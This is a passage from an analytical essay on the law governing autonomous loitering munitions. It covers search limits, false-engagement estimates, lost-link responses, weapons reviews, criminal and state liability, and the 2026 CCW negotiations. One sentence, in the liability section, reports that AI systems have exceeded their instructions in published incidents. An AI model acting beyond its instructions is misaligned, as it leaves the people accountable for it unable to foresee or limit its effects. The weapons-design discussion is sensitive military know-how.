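Keeping civilians out of the area is the most valuable limit, because the munition cannot hit people who aren't there. At sea and in the air, forces can declare a zone closed to civilian traffic and enforce it. On land they can use barriers, signs and spoken warnings. But civilians often enter closed areas anyway, because their fields are there, shelling has cut the other road, or nobody told them. Boulanin and colleagues judge that fences and signs around minefields failed to reduce the risk to civilians. A civilian who drives around a roadblock into a closed area is still legally a civilian.

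Live supervision lets a person respond to what is happening now, while the other limits rely on predictions. It fails when the supervisor is bored or overloaded, or when the communications link is jammed. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots: one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people. Few armies will provide that many, and an army that assigns one supervisor to ten munitions should not expect that person to catch most mistakes.

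The supervisor also needs a stop command that arrives in time. The delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues. An enemy may try to call off attacks by sending fake stop commands, so the munition has to verify each command without adding much delay.

### Limits built into the weapon

Self-deactivation can stop a weapon when no command gets through. The ICRC also wants a backup mechanism in weapons that users cannot stop, but holds that such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty of precautions. That is plainly right, because a munition that switches off at 14:40 can still attack a family at 14:20.

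The mechanism can also fail. Suppose 300 munitions find no target, and 1 in 100 fails to disable its warhead. That leaves three live warheads in the desert. An independent backup with the same failure rate would cut the expected number to 0.03, but if both mechanisms run off one battery, both will fail if it goes flat.

A ban on the weapon loosening its own mission settings protects all the other limits. Without it, a munition that has found nothing might widen its search or accept weaker matches. The munition may still shrink its area or cancel its mission when cloud moves in. A simple program, separate from the image recognition, can check the position, the time and the number of strikes before each dive, so that an error in recognizing a target does not also cause the munition to break these limits.

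These limits are harder to guarantee for groups of weapons. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may develop behaviour that nobody can predict with certainty. For example, one munition might pass a target to another whose time limit is later, so the limits have to bind the whole group. People can also undermine the limits by extending the mission from the control station when it is going badly. An extension exposes civilians to a new period of risk, so it needs the same checks as the original launch.

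### Estimating false engagements per mission

Suppose a version of the munition with more fuel searches for two hours. Four civilian vehicles an hour enter the area, and the munition encounters each of them once. In trials it spared all 600 of the civilian vehicles it encountered, which by the 3/*n* rule supports an upper bound of 0.5% per encounter. Multiplying these figures gives a ceiling for the mission:

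4 vehicles an hour × 2 hours × 0.005 = 0.04 false engagements

That is up to 4 in every 100 missions, though the true figure may be far lower.

Now suppose a roadblock cuts the traffic to one vehicle an hour, and the commander allows only one hour. The ceiling falls to 1 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.005, or 0.5 in 100 missions, because the munition has one chance to make a mistake instead of eight, even though it is no better at recognising vehicles. The army would need 4,800 clean trials to reach the same ceiling by testing alone, with the original traffic and duration.

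| Civilian traffic | Hours active | Encounters | Ceiling on false engagements in 100 such missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 an hour | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 an hour | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 an hour | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 an hour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 an hour | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 an hour, plus 60 vehicles fleeing a town | 2 | 68 | 34 |

This munition can strike only once, so the exact ceilings are a little lower, such as 3.9 in the first row and 29 in the last.

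The traffic figure is also an estimate. If analysts watched the road for three hours and counted 12 vehicles, the long-run average could plausibly be from two to seven an hour. At seven an hour, the ceiling is 7 in 100 missions. Even that range assumes that vehicles arrive independently and that traffic on the day of the mission resembles traffic on the day of the count. The second assumption fails if only one of those days is a market day.

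The estimate is even less reliable when displaced people may pass through the area. Suppose planners see a 5% chance that 60 vehicles will flee a nearby town by that route. Averaging this in raises the ceiling only from 4 to 5.5 in 100 missions, but if the vehicles do come, the munition will encounter 68 civilian vehicles. Some will be tractors pulling trailers full of people, or cars with mattresses on the roof, and the 0.5% bound does not apply if the trials included nothing like them.

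Planners should therefore treat a possible exodus as a reason to stop rather than as one more term in an average. Someone should watch the roads out of the town and have the authority to cancel the mission when people start to leave. If nobody can watch the roads, or if nobody can recall the munition, the army should not release it while there is fighting near the town.

This mission would fail the test of civilian absence for an exception if four civilian vehicles entered the area each hour, or even one. The calculation is more useful for the small risk that remains after the army has closed the area properly. If one vehicle still enters in every 20 one-hour missions, the ceiling is one false engagement in 4,000 missions.

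### What the estimate leaves to the commander

The estimate helps the commander apply the principle of distinction by judging whether civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, which is the ICRC's test for an indiscriminate attack, but the law doesn't set a permitted percentage. The estimate doesn't cover tank crews who have surrendered, because the 600 trials involved only civilian vehicles.

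What the duty of precautions requires depends on the alternatives available. A ceiling of 0.5 in 100 missions is too high if the radio link works and an operator could easily approve each target. Elsewhere, a ceiling of 4 in 100 might be the lowest the army can feasibly achieve, though the attack would still have to meet the other legal requirements.

Proportionality concerns harm to people and property, but the estimate counts only strikes. If every false engagement killed one farmer, a ceiling of 4 would mean up to four deaths in 100 missions. If each killed all 40 people on a bus, it would mean up to 160. Neither figure includes civilians harmed by a strike on a real tank. The commander must also weigh the harm against the military advantage, and Boulanin and colleagues argue that nobody can quantify the relationship between the two. Nor does a low average justify a particular launch.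 A commander who has just seen a bus heading for the area must consider the expected harm to the people on it when judging that attack.

How much the estimate can settle also depends on how IHL is interpreted. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the same Stockholm institute, describe two readings. Under the first, the law regulates only effects, so armies may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. The second adds that people must make certain evaluations themselves. A very low ceiling would settle much of the question under the first reading, but under the second it is only evidence for a person who still has to decide. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because even under the first someone must choose how low the ceiling has to be.

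### Old intelligence should shorten the mission

The ICRC says that attackers need timely information, which they should keep collecting up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A commander can turn this into a time limit. Suppose a reconnaissance flight finds no civilians in the search area or within 30 kilometres of it. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour from just beyond that distance could reach the search area in 30 minutes, so the finding holds for 30 minutes after the aircraft took the pictures.

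The munition may search only for whatever remains of those 30 minutes when it is activated. If the pictures are 10 minutes old by then, it may search for 20 minutes, and if they are 30 minutes old, it may not search at all. To use the original munition's full 40 minutes with 10-minute-old pictures, the army would have to survey a belt 50 kilometres wide. In general, the permitted time is *d*/*v* − *a*, where *d* is the width of the clear belt, *v* is the speed of the fastest likely civilian vehicle and *a* is the age of the pictures.

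A new survey of the area restarts the time limit. Designers can enforce the limit by making the munition stop searching unless a person renews its permission, and by allowing renewal only after that person has seen new pictures. This rule accounts for people who arrive after a survey, but not for people the survey missed, such as a family sheltering in a barn that the aircraft photographed from above. If the area contains places to hide, someone has to check them by other means or choose a different area.

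### What to do when the link drops

A supervised weapon needs a programmed response to losing its link. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set area as responses for a weapon that malfunctions or strays outside its limits. The main options for a lost link are to hold fire, return or continue.

Holding fire suits short breaks in the link, as when a ridge blocks the signal for a minute. The munition keeps circling but may not attack. When the link returns, the operator should look at the scene again before letting it resume, because other vehicles may have driven in. But an enemy can protect its tanks for as long as it can jam the link. The munition also burns fuel while it circles and eventually has to come down.

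Flying the munition back removes the danger from the search area and may save an expensive weapon. But many loitering munitions cannot land safely, and the return flight carries an explosive charge over friendly troops and perhaps over villages. The enemy may also be jamming satellite navigation. The munition should therefore lock its warhead as soon as it turns back, and planners should choose in advance an empty place where it can crash if it can't get home.

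Letting the munition continue after its link drops keeps most of its military value, but is also the response most open to abuse. If a supervisor would stop three-quarters of mistaken dives, supervision lowers the ceiling in the first example from 4 to 1 in 100 missions. When the link drops and the munition continues, the ceiling returns to 4 for the rest of the mission. The enemy decides when to jam, so a commander who accepted a risk of 1 in 100 because the weapon was supervised could be running a risk of nearly 4 in 100 from the first minutes of the mission.

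If a weapon loses contact with its operator, the best default is for it to hold fire for a few minutes and then return, or come down in a preselected place with its warhead disabled. If it is already diving at a vehicle that no person has approved, it should break off. An army may let a weapon continue only if it justified the exception without relying on supervision, every other limit still applies and the intelligence is still fresh. A ship's defensive gun, which an operator aboard controls through a cable, can meet these conditions. If the cable fails during a missile attack, holding fire could result in the ship being sunk.

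### Whether the limits leave a useful weapon

A weapon confined to a small, empty area for twenty minutes can still be useful to an army, though many officers would object that it is hardly worth buying. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac name faster reactions and the ability to operate without communications as two things that autonomy offers. Limits on area and time don't slow the weapon's reactions, and it can still work under jamming if its exception does not rely on supervision. The army mainly loses the ability to search widely for hours.

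This loss hardly matters for some tasks. A ship's gun needs to cover only a few kilometres and fires for seconds at a time, and a vehicle protection system needs even less. Munitions that attack air-defence radars during an air raid need to be active only while the aircraft are passing, so a fifteen-minute limit may fit the mission exactly. Boulanin and colleagues note that armies have used autonomous weapons for decades in narrow tasks with strictly defined settings, which suggests that the weapons remain useful under such limits.

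Searching for tanks is an intermediate case, in which the limits make the weapon more expensive but still useful. A munition that cruises at 30 metres a second and scans a strip 400 metres wide can search about 86 square kilometres in two hours, but only about 14 in twenty minutes. The army can cover the larger area while the survey is still fresh by sending six munitions at once for twenty minutes each, although six munitions cost more than one and could make six strikes.

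In other cases these limits do remove its value. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a fictional night attack on a supply convoy approaching a canal bridge. The convoy has two armoured vehicles, two military trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries munitions or air-defence parts, but nobody knows which one. Civilian traffic keeps merging with the convoy, and in one variant the military trucks look like ordinary freight lorries. Thickening cloud will soon degrade the sensors, and if the attackers wait, the convoy may spread out into a more populated area.

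Suppose the attackers limit an autonomous weapon to armoured vehicles, a short stretch of road by the bridge, ten minutes and two strikes. The weapon then cannot attack the most important target, a commercial lorry carrying munitions, and civilians may still be driving beside the vehicles it can attack. If the attackers add commercial lorries to the permitted targets, the weapon may destroy the munitions, but it may equally destroy a lorry full of vegetables. No choice of limits solves this, because the attackers don't know which lorry holds the munitions. They need a person to approve each target, and that person may have to let the convoy through. The munitions could then kill the attackers' own soldiers, which is a disadvantage of requiring approval.

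An enemy can also learn the limits. Tank crews who know that the munition stops searching after twenty minutes will stay under cover until then, and if an army never attacks trucks, its enemy will use more of them. Commanders can keep the settings secret and vary them between missions, as long as the settings never exceed what the tests and the latest survey support.

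## Legal review, authorisation and responsibility

Before the munition over the desert may strike without human approval, lawyers have to review the weapon, a senior official has to authorise the exception, and a commander has to judge the particular attack. If the munition then hits a minibus, investigators have to work out whether any of these people did something wrong.

### The weapons review under Article 36

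Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The Protocol does not specify how states should carry out a review or require them to publish it, and no international body checks the results. Akkus's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law* (2020), surveys the review procedures of eight states, including Australia, Britain, Sweden and the United States.

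Akkus doubts that fully autonomous systems are weapons in the strict sense and calls them "robot combatants", whereas the ICRC treats them as weapons. The label makes little difference to legal review, because Article 36 also covers new means and methods of warfare.

The reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. The last question is the hardest to settle for an autonomous weapon, because the law requires that users be able to direct a weapon at a "specific military objective". Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, found that lawyers disagree over how specific the objective has to be. Some accept a class of targets, while others argue that for autonomous weapons it must be one particular target. On the stricter reading, a munition that searches for any tank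 of two models would fail its review however few mistakes it made. States that field radar-hunting munitions evidently use the looser reading.

The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use, so the army has to describe that use in some detail. For the desert munition, the reviewer needs to know the target profile, what the sensors can and cannot detect, and how far the warhead's fragments fly. The reviewer also needs the full test results, including those for each protected class, adversarial trials and lost links, and a description of how the army will train the people who launch the munition. Few lawyers can assess all this alone, so most need help from engineers who did not build the weapon.

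The phrase "in some or all circumstances" also means that the reviewer can rarely answer with a plain yes, because the munition may be lawful over empty gravel but unlawful in a market town. If the reviewer writes only "lawful", a unit that receives the munition years later cannot tell that nobody considered towns. An approval should therefore list the terrain, targets, civilian traffic and enemy countermeasures that the reviewer considered, and the army should treat any other use as unreviewed.

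The ICRC expects a rigorous review to produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty. But states disagree about which limits existing law contains, so the same munition could pass review in one country and fail in another. This is partly why the ICRC does not accept reviews as a substitute for international rules.

### The commander's separate duty

A successful review does not make any particular attack lawful. The reviewer considers how an army expects to use the weapon, perhaps years ahead, while the commander has to consider the circumstances of each attack. A commander who knows that refugees are on the road cannot cite the review as a defence. The law also forbids any use of a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, however careful the commander is.

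The commander also has to understand the weapon. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, whose users must know whether a bomb steers by satellite or by laser, because false satellite signals can defeat the first kind and smoke can defeat the second. Someone launching the desert munition likewise needs to know how dust or dusk affects its camera. Bruun and colleagues report that states and experts agree that users need some knowledge of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings, but not on how much, or on how far ahead users may make the legal judgement. An approval that lists its conditions makes the commander's job easier, because checking the day's weather and traffic against a list is much easier than studying a neural network.

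### Opaque systems and systems that learn

Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular vehicle a high score. The ICRC wants an autonomous weapon to be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for a legal reviewer to anticipate how it will operate. If this standard required an explanation of every score, it would exclude most modern image recognition.

As long as conditions resemble the tests, supporters of these weapons can rightly argue that a long test record is a better guide than an explanation, and that nobody can fully explain how a gunner recognises a tank either. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, the test record may no longer apply. To judge whether it does, the reviewer needs some understanding of what the software responds to. An opaque system could therefore pass a review for narrow, heavily tested conditions and fail one for general use.

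A munition that learns in flight is as hard to review as to test, because an army cannot carry out a legal review between dives. A 2021 draft before the CCW's expert group, which the ICRC quotes, warned that self-learning "could introduce a risk of unpredictability".

More often, engineers retrain the software on the ground and send out a new version. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or strikes targets. Adding a troop carrier to the permitted targets would plainly require a new review, while changing a colour on the operator's map would not. Retraining on more pictures of the same tanks is harder to classify, because nobody knows what it has changed until testers run the new version. They could run both versions on the same 5,000 scenes and give a lawyer every scene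 where the outputs differ, and the lawyer could look at all of them if there were 40.

Reviews also delay software updates. If engineers retrain the software every two weeks and a review takes six, the army must fly either a version at least six weeks old or one that nobody has reviewed. The reviewer can shorten the delay by approving a class of updates in advance, such as retraining for the same targets in the same conditions, provided each version passes the full tests again. Any other update would still need a new review.

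### The American approval procedure

The United States adds a senior policy review to the legal one. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve a weapon before it enters formal development and again before the military fields it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

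| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous munition with no autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Munition with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | Required |
| Supervised weapon defending a crewed ship, a vehicle with people aboard or a staffed base against sudden or mass attack, and striking only objects | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel, and striking only objects | Exempt |
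| Autonomous system that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt |
| Autonomous weapon that selects people | Required |

Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review. The exemption for crewed ships and staffed bases closely matches the clearest exceptions identified earlier. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser because it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massive, and nobody aboard will die if the defence holds fire. An exemption from senior review is therefore not enough to justify letting a weapon strike without human approval.

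Before development, the officials must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and takes account of risks to non-targets. The weapon must finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator. The officials also need plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon has undergone realistic tests that allow for enemy action, that operators are trained and understand the controls, that the legal review is complete, and that engineers can correct the software quickly. The military must also have a way to notice when the weapon's surroundings, data or use have changed.

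The list does not require anyone to show why a person could not approve each target, which is the central question for an exception, and it does not set a maximum error rate. The Directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That wording is reasonable for a general policy, but it lets the officials decide what is acceptable each time.

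An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. The military service that owns the weapon must submit it for review, and can ask a working group whether a review is necessary. Whether a weapon is reviewed again therefore depends largely on how the service interprets "substantially".

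In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. But the Directive sets no expiry date for waivers, so a waiver could outlast the urgent need that prompted it.

It is hard to tell how strict the procedure is in practice. In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that the Directive had not required any system to undergo the senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. But later that year, in October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would do so.

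The January 2023 procedure still seems to be in force, although the 90-day deadline for updating it, set by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, though it could have issued one without announcing it. A new text may also be listed under "Department of War", the department's secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

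Congress has meanwhile included a provision on the notification of waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. A Senate panel has also approved rules on autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote does not make them law.

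### How Britain differs

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Serving military lawyers carry out the reviews at several stages of a purchase and give written advice, which the government does not normally publish.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares different forces' standards for human control. Britain's rules on military AI, in a version dated November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight". Wider defence ministry doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. Neither this doctrine nor the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires a person to approve every target, though the British wording sounds stricter. The British doctrine could still allow a ship's gun to fire automatically under supervision.

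One advantage of the American procedure is that outsiders can read which weapons need whose approval and what those officials must verify. The British legal review rests on a firmer obligation, since a minister cannot waive a treaty duty on the grounds of urgent need. A state designing its own procedure could combine both advantages.

### The file for an exception

Neither procedure produces a document that explains why a particular weapon may strike without human approval in a particular place. An army that wants an exception should have to write one. For the desert munition, the file might contain the following:

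| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop an armoured breakthrough in one named sector |
| Why approval is impossible | Jamming blocks video throughout the sector, and the army has tried relay aircraft and cable-guided drones without success |
| Test results | Software version, conditions tested, and no false engagements in 3,000 independent encounters with each protected class |
| Limits | Two tank models, a marked area, 20 minutes per mission, four munitions at once, and pictures of the area no more than 10 minutes old at launch |
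| Authoriser | One named general from outside the unit that will use the munition |
| Expiry | After 60 days or when the breakthrough ends, whichever comes sooner |
| Logs | What the army will record, where it will keep the records, and who may read them |
| Suspension | Any false engagement, software change, new enemy countermeasure or sign of civilians in the sector |

The entry on why approval is impossible needs the most scrutiny because it is the easiest to write carelessly. The unit should report what it measured and which alternatives it tried, not just "heavy jamming", so that someone else can check the claim.

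A single authoriser is better than a committee for this decision. The three American officials bring different expertise, but each can assume that the others have examined the case more carefully. They could still advise the general, and the file should record any objections from them or the legal reviewer.

The exception expires so that someone has to review the evidence again. If nobody renews it, the munition returns to semi-autonomous use. This will frustrate an army in the middle of a battle, which may lose some targets while it waits for renewal. But renewal can be quick if little has changed, and the old approval offers little assurance once circumstances are very different.

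*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every AI system to an identified legal person, who could revoke its authority to act. Software would check whether that authority is still valid each time the system acts. This would work well for a munition's named authoriser while the munition is on the ground. In flight, enemy jamming might stop a revocation from reaching the munition, so its own software must also enforce the expiry date and the end of the mission.

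### Investigating one wrongful strike

Suppose the army launches the munition under this exception, with permission to search from 14:20 to 14:40. At 14:31 it hits a minibus inside the search area and kills nine people who were fleeing a town.

The investigators first need to know what happened before the launch. The logs should record the software version and settings, who activated the munition, when the reconnaissance aircraft took its pictures, and every report about civilians that had reached the command post. A report that people were leaving the town matters much more if it arrived at 14:10 than if it arrived at 14:35. All these records can be kept on the ground, where neither jamming nor the explosion needs to affect them.

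Records from the flight are harder to get, because the munition destroys itself and the exception exists because video cannot get through. A message with only the time, position, label and score might need about 100 bytes, and could get through jamming that blocks pictures. The wreckage may also hold data, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Designers could add a small protected memory that keeps the last few images, encrypted so the enemy cannot learn from them.

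Engineers can run the same software version on those images to see whether it still labels the minibus a tank, so the army has to keep every version it has flown. If the error repeats, every copy of the munition has the flaw. If it doesn't, the investigators have to consider a damaged sensor, a hacked munition or a faulty log. The investigators should report to someone outside the chain of command that authorised the exception, since that chain has an obvious interest in blaming the machine.

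### Who could be criminally liable

Suppose the logs show that the commander received the report about the refugees at 14:10 and launched anyway. Whether this is a war crime depends mainly on what the commander knew and intended. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the commander meant to attack civilians, or knew that the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander who hoped the refugees would take another road may have been reckless without meeting either standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for some unlawful attacks, so the outcome could depend on the court. National courts and courts martial can also punish carelessness, for example as manslaughter or neglect of duty.

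Commanders can also be liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule does not fit the minibus case well, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Akkus examined proposals to apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons, or to split responsibility among several people, and found them unworkable. The commander who launched the munition is better treated as having carried out an attack than as having supervised a subordinate.

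An operator may have had a brief picture of the minibus and a working stop command. An operator who recognised the passengers as civilians and deliberately let the dive continue could face a serious charge, although prosecutors may find a crime by omission harder to prove. If the picture appeared four seconds before impact, the operator could not have done anything. A manifestly unlawful order to let the dive continue would be no defence.

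Developers usually work years before the strike, with no particular attack in mind. An engineer who deliberately trained the software to attack minibuses could be an accomplice to a war crime. One who hid failed tests, knowing the army would rely on the results, might face domestic charges such as fraud or manslaughter. An honest programming mistake is rarely a crime, even when it kills nine people.

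### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The state can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the munition selected the minibus, because its soldiers launched the munition.

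However, the state is responsible only if there was a violation. If everyone followed the file, the area had looked empty at 14:20 and the munition's error was very rare, the state could argue that it took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake. That argument fails under the ICRC's test for indiscriminate attacks if the commander could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles to trigger a strike. A state bound by Article 36 would commit a separate breach if it had never reviewed the munition.

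Victims' families may get nothing even when the violation is clear, because states are largely immune from lawsuits in each other's courts. A state that grants exceptions should therefore commit in advance to compensating victims of false engagements without making them prove fault. The state has accepted a known rate of error in return for a military advantage, so the victims should not have to bear the losses.

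### Whether autonomy leaves no one answerable

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". It may be impossible to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand, and civil claims against programmers and developers also face legal obstacles. States would then be unable to fully meet their duty to prosecute serious violations and provide reparations. For example, in the version of the minibus case in which everyone followed the file, a court might convict nobody for the nine deaths.

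Many lawyers argue that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, since the law binds them and not the weapon. Experts at a workshop that informed the report by Bruun and colleagues held that accountability cannot pass to machines. The people legally responsible for using a weapon must be able to reasonably foresee and limit its effects. On this view, a commander who cannot foresee what a munition will do is wrong to launch it. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar argument about civil liability. Because AI systems have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, someone who deploys one cannot escape liability by saying that its particular mistake was unpredictable. Akkus, a critic of these weapons, accepts that, unlike rifles, they leave a digital trail that can help bring criminals to justice.

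This reply is convincing about the responsibility of states and of anyone who launches a weapon without understanding it. It is less convincing about war crimes, because a commander can be careless without intending to kill civilians. Ordinary weapons leave the same gap in criminal responsibility when a faulty fuse sends a shell into a house. But a soldier who fires at a minibus has made a decision that a court can examine, whereas with an autonomous munition that decision is spread over a training set, a file and a launch order. Autonomy could therefore cause more wrongful killings to count legally as accidents.

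Akkus concludes that human control is meaningful only if a person is responsible for selecting the target and deciding to strike, which would leave no room for exceptions. Semi-autonomous use narrows the responsibility gap, since investigators can ask what the operator saw and why the operator approved the strike. Some of the gap remains, because an operator who trusted an outdated database, as may have happened at Minab, did not intend to kill civilians.

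States could address much of the remaining problem by making it an offence under military law to launch a munition outside the limits in its file, or to falsify the file's evidence. Prosecutors would need to prove only that an officer knew the limits and broke them. The offence would not cover a first error by a munition whose users obeyed every rule, but that error suspends the exception. A commander who launches the same version the next day also knows what it did to the minibus, and can no longer claim that a second strike of that kind was unforeseeable.

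## Writing the restriction into national and international rules

A commander can keep a weapon in its semi-autonomous setting without any new law, but the next commander can change the setting. For the restriction to last, a state has to write it into a statute or a defence ministry directive, or agree on it with other states in a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade, but the text they have agreed on does not contain the restriction.

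### The December draft and the September report

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts worked on "elements of an instrument", passages that states could later put into a treaty or a non-binding document. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text, one version of which is dated 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

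| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated" combination that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening | A combination "operating together" that is capable of doing this in a way that results in loss of life |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
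| Predictability | States should ensure that people understand the weapon's limits and anticipated effects | People must be able to understand them |
| Targets | "Military objects" inside a defined perimeter | In the last week, the ICRC asked for "military objectives by nature" |
| Number of strikes | One of the limits on the scale of an operation | In the last week, the ICRC and several states asked the chair to put it back |
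| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |

Delegates spent much of the final week debating the order of the words "human", "judgment" and "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one meeting, records Israel's argument that "human judgment and control" suggests continuous human control over the weapon. Israel said people can also exercise judgment when they design a system, plan a mission or activate a weapon. Britain supported the new order because human mechanisms are only one of the kinds of control that lawful use may require. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States had objected to the older phrase in 2025, arguing that the term was new,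 that IHL does not require it and that states interpret it differently. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to apply "human" to both nouns.

The new order makes it easier to count a software limit as control. A boundary stored in the munition's memory is a useful form of control, but it does not protect a crew that surrenders inside the boundary. States that want a person to judge each target would have had to say so separately under either wording.

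The change on predictability is small but could matter. On 3 September, In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that people *can* understand. Singapore had defended the word "anticipated", correctly arguing that the law depends on what an attacker expected and does not require perfect prediction. But if the text requires only that people "can" understand a weapon's effects, a good manual might satisfy it even if nobody in the unit has read it. A national rule can close this gap by requiring the person who activates the weapon to have passed a course on it.

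States disagreed about whether the measures on limits were duties or suggestions. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional. The ICRC called the measures a mandatory minimum, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

The December draft's term "military objects" is also loose. The Protocol's term is "military objectives", and an army could call a requisitioned truck a military object while it is carrying ammunition. Anyone relying on the September report for a limit on targets or on the number of strikes should check paragraph 36 of the adopted version, which deals with such measures.

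### Neither text requires approval of each target

The December draft calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. A commander could meet these requirements by sending the munition over the valley for forty minutes, limited to one strike on either of two models of tank, and no one would have to approve the particular tank it hits.

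The September report does not require approval of every target either. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood the text not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. That is one state's reading, but opponents of autonomous weapons had not asked for approval of every target either. The ICRC told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that users must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

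Singapore gave the clearest objection to anything stricter. Under a proposal before the group, people would have kept the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that missiles may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument for exempting air defence, but it hardly applies to a munition that circles for forty minutes.

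The report's definition supports the restriction more than its rules do. In den Bosch recorded that the group understood the definition, in paragraph 25, to count a weapon as autonomous if people choose only a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to strike. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently. That phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The United States draws a similar line between a particular tank formation and a model of tank. States that disagree about much else have therefore accepted a description of the boundary that a semi-autonomous rule needs.

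They were less clear about timing. Israel wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement, arguing in a United Nations meeting that a human has already made the critical judgement once personnel have determined the specific target. This argument is reasonable for a tank that an operator selected ten seconds ago, but much weaker for a formation that someone saw twenty minutes ago and that has since scattered among farms.

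Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress states had made but gave them enough to start negotiating. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, reported that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection.

### The November decision

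The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every few years to decide what the treaty's members do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals for negotiations that were before the conference. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and, by the end of that year, a draft of a protocol (a binding addition to the treaty). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

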